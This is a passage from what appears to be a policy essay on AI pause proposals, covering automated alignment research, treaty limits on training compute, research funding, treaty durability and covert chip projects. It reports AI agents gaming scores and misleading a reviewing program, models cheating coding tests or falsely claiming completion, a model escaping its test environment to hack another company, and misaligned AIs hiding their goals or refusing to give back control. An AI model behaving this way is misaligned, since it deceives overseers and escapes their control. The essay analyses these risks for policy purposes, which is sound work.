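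A pause proposal would therefore need two exit conditions, one for handoff and a stricter one for superintelligence. The handoff condition would matter more, because after handoff the AIs would largely decide whether the superintelligence condition had been met.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AIs might later hand decisions back, so people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions in the meantime. Keeping them seems sensible and not very burdensome. But it would help only if the AIs were willing to give up control, and a badly misaligned AI probably wouldn't be.

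### What automated researchers have achieved

The strongest evidence that AI systems can do alignment research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one high-end chip to train a small model, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's findings and reuse their code.

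The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved. If a model was truthful in 60% of test cases and a method raised this to 80%, the method had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test, so an agent couldn't win by excelling at a single test. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

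For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on an extra test the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the faults only became less common and did not disappear. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test or revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in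 model fees, compared with $150 for a human.

Another experiment is closer to what Plan A needs, because the AI doing the research was slightly weaker than the one it was trying to align. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the two models differed by only two points on a capability index (156 and 158), and both were well below the level at which Plan A would pause. The experiment also measured only faults that researchers already knew how to test for.

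Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most cases, the agent ran the same model again in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluation itself.

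All these results come from tasks that a benchmark or an automated audit could score, and Chen and colleagues warn that they may not hold for open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some faults have no tests yet, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to measure. Agents working on these faults would have no score to improve.

The agents also tended to have similar ideas. About 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking relied on teaching it to prefer one answer to another. This similarity did little harm on tasks where a familiar approach worked. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods, the results were better for power-seeking and worse for sycophancy. But if alignment needs an idea that isn't in the literature, a billion copies of a few models might explore far less than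 one would expect from their number.

### When nobody can check the answer

The most detailed case against relying on AIs to do alignment research is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute. They argue that AIs could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if none of the AIs were scheming.

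Some research tasks, such as checking whether a proof is valid or a program runs, have clear answers. Others depend on judgement, and for some of these human judgement is consistently unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment involves many tasks of this last kind. Nobody can safely release a superintelligence to see whether it causes harm, so researchers have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as studies of weaker models and honesty tests. Scientists have often been wrong about such questions until experiments corrected them, as physicists were about the ether, but an experiment that showed researchers were wrong about a superintelligence might itself be catastrophic.

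Even if every study is correct, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. It passes ten tests, each of which an honest model would always pass and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. A model that passes all ten then has about a 17% chance of being a schemer. More tests based on the same theory would barely reduce that chance, even if a billion AIs were running them. A government would do better to have some of those AIs investigate whether the theory is right.

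AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures for impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Developers can usually catch such errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to catch than mistakes in human research. A long pause would help with some of these problems more than others.

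| Why mistakes may be harder to catch | Would a longer pause help? |
|---|---|
| Training rewards AIs for work that looks right to human reviewers | Only if researchers find a better way to reward them |
| AIs make mistakes that humans wouldn't make or expect | Yes, as reviewers learn what to look for |
| Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes | Partly, if different companies' models check each other, though their training data may overlap |
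| AIs produce more research than people can review | Yes, if governments hold research to the speed of review |
| Some arguments may be too difficult for humans to follow | Perhaps, if AIs can find simpler ones |

The most serious problem seems to be that reviewers reward any work in which they find no mistakes. Each round of training may therefore remove the mistakes they would have noticed and leave the rest. More years of the same training could make the AI systems' research more persuasive without making it more accurate.

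Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. Developers could train AIs on tasks that people can mark and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't, but it is hard to measure whether it has. They could also divide a difficult judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate it until a human needs to settle only one point. Existing versions of this method have no good way to combine many uncertain answers that depend on one another, as a safety assessment has to do.

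Both ideas can be tested without a pause. Researchers could give AIs projects that human scientists finished after the AIs' training data ended, and see whether the AIs reach the same conclusions. They could also ask non-experts to judge AI work with various kinds of help, and have experts check how often the non-experts were right.

### Would AI researchers reduce the risk?

In a race, AI labour may well help capability research more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability researchers usually get quick, clear feedback on their work. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because the harder faults might appear only when an AI has been working for days. Under a ceiling on capability, developers couldn't use the results to build more capable systems while alignment caught up. The case for using AI systems as researchers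 is therefore stronger under Plan A than for a company in a race. But research into new kinds of AI might show how to make AI more capable, and people would still have that knowledge if the ceiling were later removed.

The pause also adds risk, because expert-level AIs have to exist before they can help with alignment research. Kokotajlo recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI could see that something had gone wrong, but Kokotajlo worries more about an AI that realises it is misaligned and hides this until it no longer needs to.

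MIRI's researchers, as Kokotajlo understands them, expect Plan A to fail before it produces a trustworthy AI workforce. They think the people in charge would at some point mistakenly approve AIs that only seemed aligned. Being able to extend the pause would not help, because nobody would know an extension was needed. Humans would then use the misaligned AIs to study alignment, and might accept whatever the AIs produced.

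Kokotajlo answers that humans can still judge AI behaviour at expert level. If an AI does a task that a human expert could do, the expert can say what it should have done. This is convincing for writing code or running an experiment, but much less so for deciding whether ten experiments show that a future superintelligence will be safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human experts are unreliable on this kind of question. Plan A's strategy therefore works best if most of alignment turns out to resemble engineering.

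This programme also requires AIs that are good at conceptual work. Replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project announcement, one Plan A author agreed that AIs competent enough at philosophy might be very difficult to create and wouldn't necessarily appear by default. The author called this a big concern and wished the team had thought about it more carefully, but added that under Plan A many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for many years and would hopefully make progress on the problem.

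That is a reasonable hope, but it brings back part of the difficulty that using AIs as researchers was supposed to remove. If humans first have to teach AIs to do good conceptual work, they need to be able to recognise it. Research would then proceed at human speed for the first years of the pause, and the billion AI researchers could help with the hardest part only after humans had learned to judge their answers.

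Kokotajlo thinks alignment can probably be solved with enough time if governments carry out Plan A really well. Overall, though, he expects that "we are not going to solve these problems in time", partly because he thinks governments are unlikely to adopt the plan.

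## Organising the research: what stays legal, who does it and who pays

The AI systems that Plan A would use as researchers would be illegal under MIRI's agreement, because training them would take far more computing power than it allows. The limits that stop AI from becoming more capable also restrict which alignment experiments people can run, so anyone drafting a pause agreement has to check that its limits allow the research the pause is meant to fund.

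### What fits under MIRI's limits

Scher and colleagues would require approval for training above 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would limit post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP, because people already have copies of many models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Owners of clusters above the limit, which is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, would have 120 days to move them to a monitored facility, but would keep ownership and could use the chips remotely. MIRI compares a 16-chip cluster to the one at a well-funded university laboratory.

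The chip limit is meant to make illegal training runs impractically slow. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 16 chips perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, 10²³ in six months and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days for the lowest limit, 10²², and two years for the highest, 10²⁴, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Their figures are safer for a drafter to use, since someone evading the limits would choose the faster format.

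A university could still do a lot of research within these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (model weight) for each token (word or part of a word) in the training data. With a typical 20 tokens per parameter, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with about 9 billion parameters. A 16-chip cluster could train about 20 such models a year without anyone's approval.

| Alignment experiment | Approximate training FLOP | Position under the training limits |
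|---|---|---|
| Questioning an existing model or examining its internal workings | None | Allowed |
| One attempt by an AI agent in the study by Chen and colleagues | 7 × 10¹⁷ | No approval needed |
| All 1,601 attempts in that study | 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Training a 100-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed, but probably has to use a monitored site |
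| Training a 20-billion-parameter model from scratch | 5 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| A very large round of post-training on an existing model | More than 10²³ | Banned without an exception |
| Training a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on cleaner data | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exception |

The fourth experiment probably needs a monitored site because the agreement limits a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 gigabytes for a model of this size, but sixteen H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes in total.

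Researchers could still study many large models, because the agreement lets people keep running existing ones. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Researchers would mostly lose the chance to study how faults develop while a large model is being trained. For example, to find out whether cleaner data makes a model more honest, they would ideally train two models that differed only in their data. If the models were the size of DeepSeek-V3, each would take three times the training limit. Researchers could run the test on much smaller models, but would then have to judge whether the result held for larger ones.

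Experiments that need approval could also be hard to arrange. The developer must submit all the code and give officials access to all the data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing. Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, which could be a serious obstacle for alignment researchers because they often want to test new ones. The inspectors might also have limited the connections between a site's chips so that the chips can run models but not train them.

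Another problem is that the definition of a training run includes large searches over different settings, so 20 versions of an experiment at 10²¹ FLOP each might count as one run of 2 × 10²². Good experiments need repetition, so drafters should say when repeated runs have to be added together. The treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is somewhat more favourable to applicants, since a run can go ahead if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, but the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, subject to appeal. A firm deadline for safety experiments, with permission to use an unlisted technique once, would help researchers more.

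### The exception for safety work

Scher and colleagues allow exceptions to the training limits. The agreement's technical body can authorise safety evaluations, work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An approved run can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. It is unclear whether "safety evaluations", which normally means testing a model, also covers training one to behave better. The director-general could allow such training as an "other activity", unless the US or China vetoed it.

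Under the treaty on the book's website, each exception instead needs a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, so ten members have to support it but no single government can block it. Alignment researchers would probably get exceptions faster under MIRI's version when the two powers were on good terms, but could probably depend more on the book's version when they weren't.

Neither exception applies to the separate restrictions on research. Article VIII of MIRI's agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. The technical body sorts restricted research into "controlled" work, which people can do under review, and "prohibited" work, which states may not fund, teach or publish. The article explicitly permits applied research, such as drug discovery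 and climate modelling, but does not mention alignment.

Most alignment research would be legal even without explicit permission, because it doesn't make AI much more capable or cheaper. But a university lawyer asked to approve a project could find permission for medical AI in the text and none for alignment. It would be easy to add a sentence permitting alignment research that stays within the other limits. That wouldn't settle cases where an alignment project also makes AI much more capable or cheaper.

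### A discovery that helps both safety and capability

Suppose a researcher wants to know why models learn to flatter their users. She discovers that a model learns nearly everything, including its bad habits, from a tenth of its training examples. She can easily trace the flattery to particular examples and correct it once she removes the rest. But developers could also use her method to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power.

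The pause is meant to produce findings like the first one. Article VIII is meant to stop findings like the second, because her method would let a run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP achieve what used to take 10²⁵. Jumps of about this size do happen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

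Under Article IX, she would report the discovery to a national agency through a secure system, and the agency would share her report with the technical body. If the body classed the work as prohibited, she couldn't publish it, so most alignment researchers wouldn't learn about her correction for flattery and couldn't check or use it. The technical body must also give the American and Chinese governments all compliance-related information it receives, so the two governments best able to exploit the shortcut would learn about it. One advantage is that each government would know what a secret project by the other might be using.

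A researcher who accidentally finds a dangerous shortcut while correcting earlier work could try to publish the correction without it, but a competent reader might work out the rest. Scher and colleagues base their model for secrecy on American nuclear law, which treats information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even at a private company. They also describe the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Asilomar is a better model for deciding which experiments to run, but it helps less once someone has made a dangerous discovery by accident.

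The "controlled" category is probably the best place for her work. A small group of approved researchers could continue it at a monitored site, and other teams there could check the results. Progress would be slower than with open publication, but the correction wouldn't be lost. The rules also need to protect people who report such discoveries. Article IX requires penalties strong enough to deter restricted research. It provides a way to report accidental discoveries but doesn't promise that people who report them will escape punishment, so a cautious scientist might avoid the most useful questions about how models learn.

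### Other ways to draw the line

*A Narrow Path* restricts some research at any scale. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), the plan combines licences based on computing power with a ban on AI self-improvement and a requirement that developers justify the safety of their systems. In reply to a critic, Miotti and colleagues said that the ban on AIs improving AIs applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not to human-written software. The critic pointed out that this definition seems to cover ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI.

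On the critic's reading, the ban would greatly affect alignment research. It would apparently stop the Anthropic experiment in the table, which used Claude agents to improve small models, even though one attempt used about 14,000 times less computing power than MIRI's lowest limit. It could also stop the common practice of having one model grade another's answers during training. The ban might even hinder the plan's own programme of safe-by-design AI, because the systems that learn to write mathematical proofs improve by training on one another's successes. ControlAI could exempt such work, but would then have to define which improvements were safe.

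*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also lists ways governments could enforce a research ban. They could monitor AI researchers' computers, or require developers to instruct their models not to help with research that speeds up AI progress. A model under that instruction might refuse to help the researcher studying flattery. If it did help, it could end up working on the shortcut that the rule was meant to prevent.

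A much higher limit would leave more room for experiments. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training, a thousand times MIRI's, and a separate cap of 10²⁰ operations a second on running a model, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Alignment researchers could do everything in the table under the training cap, but so could people trying to make AI more capable, which is why MIRI chose a limit below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous.

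Plan A limits what the finished system can do. Researchers could therefore train a large model many times with different data, provided it stayed below the shared ceiling, and could work on the most capable systems of the day. This makes it the least restrictive of the plans for alignment experiments. The discovery about training data would still be a problem because, although developers couldn't legally use it to exceed the ceiling, it would make a covert project ten times cheaper, and everyone would be ready to use it when the ceiling rose.

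Anyone can look for mistakes in a published result, which gives open research an important advantage over all these arrangements. The more a plan relies on secrecy, the more it should spend on independent teams that are allowed to see the work and try to prove it wrong.

### One laboratory or many

Several proposals would create an international body to do the research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis on a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. A global moratorium would bar everyone except MAGIC from developing advanced AI. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* also proposes a multinational consortium. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would create a joint laboratory, and *A Narrow Path* would create an international research unit called GUARD.

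A single secure institution could run experiments too dangerous to allow everywhere and keep a discovery like the training shortcut inside the building. It would also give member states a reason to stay in the agreement, since they would share the results. But it might commit the whole world to one mistaken approach, and its staff would have little protection if they disagreed with its leaders. Drafters could reduce these risks by putting several teams on the same site, with separate managers and budgets, and by having an outside body decide whether alignment is solved.

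One reader of the plan by Miotti and colleagues suggested that GUARD should raise money as companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions to its models. The reader thought this might win the industry's support and make GUARD more productive. But a research body that helps to judge when a pause can end shouldn't depend on selling models that the pause forbids. Customers and shareholders would want more capable models, and GUARD would profit from deciding that those models were safe.

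In MIRI's agreement, Scher and colleagues give the technical body divisions for tracking chips, controlling research and reviewing new models, among others. The only research they ask it to lead is on better ways to verify how chips are used. The agreement doesn't assign alignment research to anyone, though it would presumably stay with universities, companies and national laboratories.

The International Science and Technology Center is a precedent for employing researchers whose work a pause would ban. Governments set it up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills to states that wanted the bomb. Scher and colleagues mention it as a precedent for checking where AI researchers work, and for offering incentives as well as penalties. Any peaceful job served the centre's purpose. A similar scheme for AI could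 keep every leading researcher out of banned work, for example by moving them into weather forecasting, without producing any alignment research.

The scheme would be small by government standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Many of the 5,000 already know how large models are trained and how they fail, so offering them well-paid alignment work would be a sensible first step.

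These researchers would have to accept unusual supervision. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview them and track their employment. Both countries could also place auditors in former AI research organisations and in projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. An alignment institute staffed by former OpenAI or Anthropic employees would fit either description. Some good researchers might refuse to work under these conditions, particularly if an auditor came from a government they feared.

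If a pause lasts decades, governments will also need to train successors to today's researchers. Someone who starts work in year 25 may never have seen a frontier training run, and a ban on teaching prohibited research could keep the most relevant knowledge out of the classroom. Governments would need to preserve that knowledge somewhere, perhaps at the monitored sites. Otherwise, the people who eventually had to align a superintelligence would know less about building large models than researchers do today.

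### What it would cost

The plans include little detail about funding. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would at first pay the whole regular budget, but Scher and colleagues give no budget or staffing figures. Neither the treaty on the book's website, which relies on voluntary contributions for alignment research, nor the summary of *A Narrow Path* gives any figures. The only large staffing figure, Plan A's tens of billions of researcher-years, is for AI labour.

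Employing all 5,000 frontier researchers would cost roughly $1.5 billion a year, or $30 billion over 20 years, not counting chips or buildings. This assumes each works 2,000 hours a year at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for a human, which comes to about $300,000 per researcher. The real figure could be much higher, since many of them now earn far more.

Current grants for alignment research are much smaller. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project with £15 million, or about $20 million. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, announced a call for technical safety proposals in February 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on it. MIRI's own research budget for 2026 is $2.3 million. At $300,000 a year each, the three sums would pay for about 200 researchers for one year. They exclude spending by AI companies, which employ many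 alignment researchers but generally don't publish what they spend on them, so nobody has a reliable total. Still, a government scheme for 5,000 people would greatly expand the field.

Funders would also find it easier to plan during a halt. In November 2025, ARIA, the British agency that funds work on guaranteed safe AI, abandoned a planned selection process shortly before applications closed, explaining that frontier AI had improved faster than anyone expected when the programme was designed (ARIA, 2025). A five-year grant is a safer investment if the systems being studied will still be the most capable ones when it ends.

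Plan A would cost far more. If 5% of Kokotajlo's billion AIs worked on alignment, running those 50 million continuously at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for each agent would cost about $1.75 trillion a year. Prices will probably have fallen a long way by the mid-2030s, and the economy in the scenario is much larger than today's, so this isn't a forecast. But those AIs could otherwise do profitable work for customers, so someone would have to pay for them or order their owners to give them up.

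Critics of Plan A complain that it does little to reward safety research. The shared ceiling makes this a real problem, because a safety discovery that allows the ceiling to rise helps every company equally. Suppose one of five companies could spend $2 billion on a safety method that would let each of the five earn an extra $1 billion. Together they would gain a net $3 billion, but the company that paid for the research would lose $1 billion, so each would wait for another to do it.

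Governments could solve this with a levy and a prize. If each company paid $500 million into a fund and the successful one received the full $2.5 billion, it would end up $1 billion better off, and the others would each end up $500 million better off. The prize would also encourage people to submit methods that only looked safe, which is the failure Bowkis and colleagues fear most from automated research. The fund should therefore pay as generously for finding a fatal flaw in a proposed method as for inventing a method.

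## Testing a chosen length against the ways a pause breaks down

A research programme can be legal, well staffed and fully funded, and still fail because the pause ends before the work is done. Governments might abandon the agreement or stop enforcing it. Someone might build superintelligence in secret, or better algorithms might make it possible to build on computers that the agreement allows. If the pause holds, people go without the benefits of advanced AI for longer and stay exposed to dangers it might have reduced.

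### How long the deal itself might last

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates a roughly 35–40% risk that the deal will collapse outright or be seriously impaired within five years, with wide error bars. He thinks the two outcomes contribute about equally to that risk.

Lifland's estimate covers only five years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 8–10% a year. At that rate, 36–42% of such deals would still be sound after 10 years, 13–18% after 20 and 5–8% after 30. These figures are weak evidence because they are calculated from one person's rough guess, but they show how quickly a moderate yearly risk adds up.

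At that yearly risk of breakdown, a pause planned for 20 years would hold for about nine years on average, and doubling the planned length to 40 years would raise the average only to about ten or eleven. Halving the yearly risk would help much more, raising the chance of reaching year 20 to 36–42%.

Assuming a constant risk may overstate the danger in later years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the Plan A team's analysis gives roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, whereas a constant rate would give 58–64%. The two estimates are consistent if a deal is most fragile at the start. A deal that survived its first five years would then have a 13–20% chance of collapse or serious impairment in the next five. If the risk stayed at that lower level, 33–39% of deals would be sound after 20 years and 21–29%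 after 30. A lower later risk is plausible because inspectors would have gained experience and companies would have adapted. But the calculation combines two estimates that may not measure quite the same thing.

### What arms-control treaties suggest

If each deal had an 8–10% chance of declining each year, half would decline within about seven or eight years. Several famous arms-control treaties have lasted much longer. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty 32, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force after 56. But the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years.

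New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, suffered both kinds of decline. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, twelve years after the treaty took effect, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that it was the last binding arrangement that gave the two countries a view of each other's strategic forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, Vladimir Putin had proposed respecting the treaty's central limits for one more year, but Donald Trump declined.

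Lifland's rate looks somewhat pessimistic compared with this record, but a list of famous treaties leaves out most of the failures. For example, the United States signed SALT II in 1979 but never ratified it, and START II, signed in 1993, never took effect.

A series of treaties can also last longer than any one of them. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* describes more than five decades of largely successful cooperation between Washington and Moscow, which continued at key moments despite friction. Governments might likewise renew an AI pause every ten or fifteen years. But a gap between agreements could do more harm in an AI pause than in nuclear arms control. START expired in December 2009 and New START took effect in February 2011, and neither country used the 14 months in between to build a new arsenal, whereas a company with no limits on training could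 do a great deal in that time.

A country could also gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than on a nuclear one. A few hidden warheads make little difference between countries that have thousands, but one hidden superintelligence might be decisive. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that arms control, which counts and caps weapons, doesn't suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories and talent. That objection is weaker against plans that count chips, as both Plan A and the MIRI agreement do. The institute also argues that China is behind in several critical areas, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it sped up. If so, China might want a deal at first and lose interest once it had caught up.

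Friedman sees the same difficulty from the American side. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Inspections can reveal violations, but they don't give a country a reason to stay in a deal that no longer suits it. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse.

Another critic of the AI Futures Project plan thinks it lacks a way to settle ordinary disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that a model could learn on the job from small amounts of data. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without first knowing how such disputes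 would be settled. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that it would welcome a better design, and that muddling through this way would still be better than the present race.

Plan A needs a decision each time the ceiling rises, so the presidents would argue about it repeatedly, and any one of those disputes could damage the deal. A halt leaves less to argue about, at least until someone wants to end it. Drafters of either kind of plan could lower the risk by naming a panel to hear technical disputes and stating which limits apply while it deliberates.

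### Chips that nobody finds

Either government might run a covert project while publicly keeping the agreement. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres the size of small towns, which use as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of chip designers and manufacturers. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure, about 99%, for the share of AI computing power in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars.

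The authors calculate that a project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as AI systems improve their successors. The main reason is that AI research needs a lot of computing power. In the branch of the scenario where a government cheats, it hides the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has around 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research and development, so the covert project has roughly 1/200 as much computing power for research.

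Tom Davidson's Forethought critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, cites the team's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, the covert project would need about 40 years to do work that would take the whole industry a year.

The estimate is very sensitive to leaks, though. If the project obtained algorithms that made each of its chips ten times as effective, the 40 years would shrink to about eight. This is one reason Plan A raises capability mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can count, and discourages new algorithms, which a spy can copy. A less thorough search for chips would also shorten the time. If inspectors found only 95% of the chips, a cheat could hide more than three times as many, and by the same rule a project that needed ten years would need little more than four.

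A covert project with half a million chips could also quickly train models that exceed a FLOP threshold. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit for training, in about an hour and a half. They would reach 10²⁷, the example cap in *Keep the Future Human*, in about two months. The pause would then depend on how far those models were from superintelligence, which nobody knows.

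Such a project would be hard to keep secret for a decade. If foreign intelligence services had a 10% chance of discovering it each year, it would have a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years. One critic of Plan A thinks most chips break after about five years of use. If so, the project would have to replace nearly all of its chips from a closely watched supply chain. The critic also expects neither Washington nor Beijing to try, because a government afraid enough of AI to sign such a deal would also be afraid of its own secret AI. Another commenter replied that each government could still gain power by developing AI slightly further than the other, however dangerous both thought it was.

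The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme supports the second view. The Soviet government signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The case shows that a government may secretly develop something it has publicly agreed is abhorrent, but it overstates the risk of cheating under a chip agreement because the 1972 convention had no inspections.

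Friedman also doubts the inspections. He says that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring hasn't begun or is behind schedule. The scenario allows about three years to go from prototypes to a nearly complete count of the world's chips.

The type of pause affects what a covert project could achieve. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This is reassuring under Plan A, where the open projects keep improving until the mid-2030s. Under a halt, the open projects stop improving, so a covert project could overtake them with much weaker AI. To turn that lead into real power, it would then have to build millions of robots and vast data centres where satellites could see them, whereas under Plan A these would already exist.

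### A limit that weakens every year

A FLOP threshold weakens as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with the computing power needed for a given performance halving about every eight months, within a plausible range of five to 14 months. Across that range, training within a fixed limit would become 100 times as effective after about three to eight years.

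| Improvement in algorithms | Years until the limit admits 100 times more effective training | Value of a run at the limit after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 4.2 | 59,000 times | 3.5 billion times |
| 2 times a year | 6.6 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.3 times a year | 17.5 | 14 times | 190 times |
| 1.12 times a year | 42 | 3 times | 9 times |

With a hundredfold improvement, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP does today, several times what outside analysts think GPT-4 took. The 20-year figure in the first row is absurd as a forecast, because no trend that steep continues for ever. But even the ten-year figure would make an agreement based on chips unworkable. To keep the effective limit constant, governments would have to lower the legal limit to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about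 12 hours. *Introducing Plan A* draws the same conclusion. Once ordinary university hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines, so no deal can rely on verification alone.

So a pause of decades depends on slowing the research. Cutting improvement from a factor of 3 per year to a factor of 1.3 would mean making it about four times slower. The Plan S sketch in *AI 2040* describes progress becoming at least ten times slower, as in the last row of the table, after major countries ban AI research and computer scientists come to regard it as biologists regard human cloning. One sympathetic reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough. He expects a tenfold slowdown to require intrusive surveillance and to cause many more disputes about which research is legitimate than cloning has.

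A cap on computing power would itself slow algorithmic progress. One commenter under the AI Futures Project announcement estimates that about 90% of this progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, researchers restricted to small clusters would find fewer improvements, and some of those they did find would be of little use on small models. Another participant would rely mainly on this effect, restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithm research continue more slowly, and thinks that in many possible worlds this alone would provide 15–30 years. That estimate is consistent with algorithmic progress of around 1.3 times a year, though the participant doesn't derive it from a rate.

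A third commenter objects that limits on data centres don't stop researchers from discovering a fundamentally more efficient way for AI to learn. The transformer became the basis of the industry because Google published it, so this commenter would restrict what researchers can publish and teach, and give access only to people with security clearance. Kokotajlo is open to stricter rules if governments are willing to impose them, but worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the safety cases.

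The average rate doesn't resolve that argument, because a single discovery of the kind the objector fears could make a threshold useless overnight, whether the usual rate was 3 or 1.1. Ordinary progress is simpler to address. Drafters could write a falling limit into the text, for example one that drops by a quarter each year unless the governing council agrees to stop it. Under MIRI's consensus rule, the council would then need consensus to stop the tightening, rather than to tighten the limit in the first place.

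### What the wait costs

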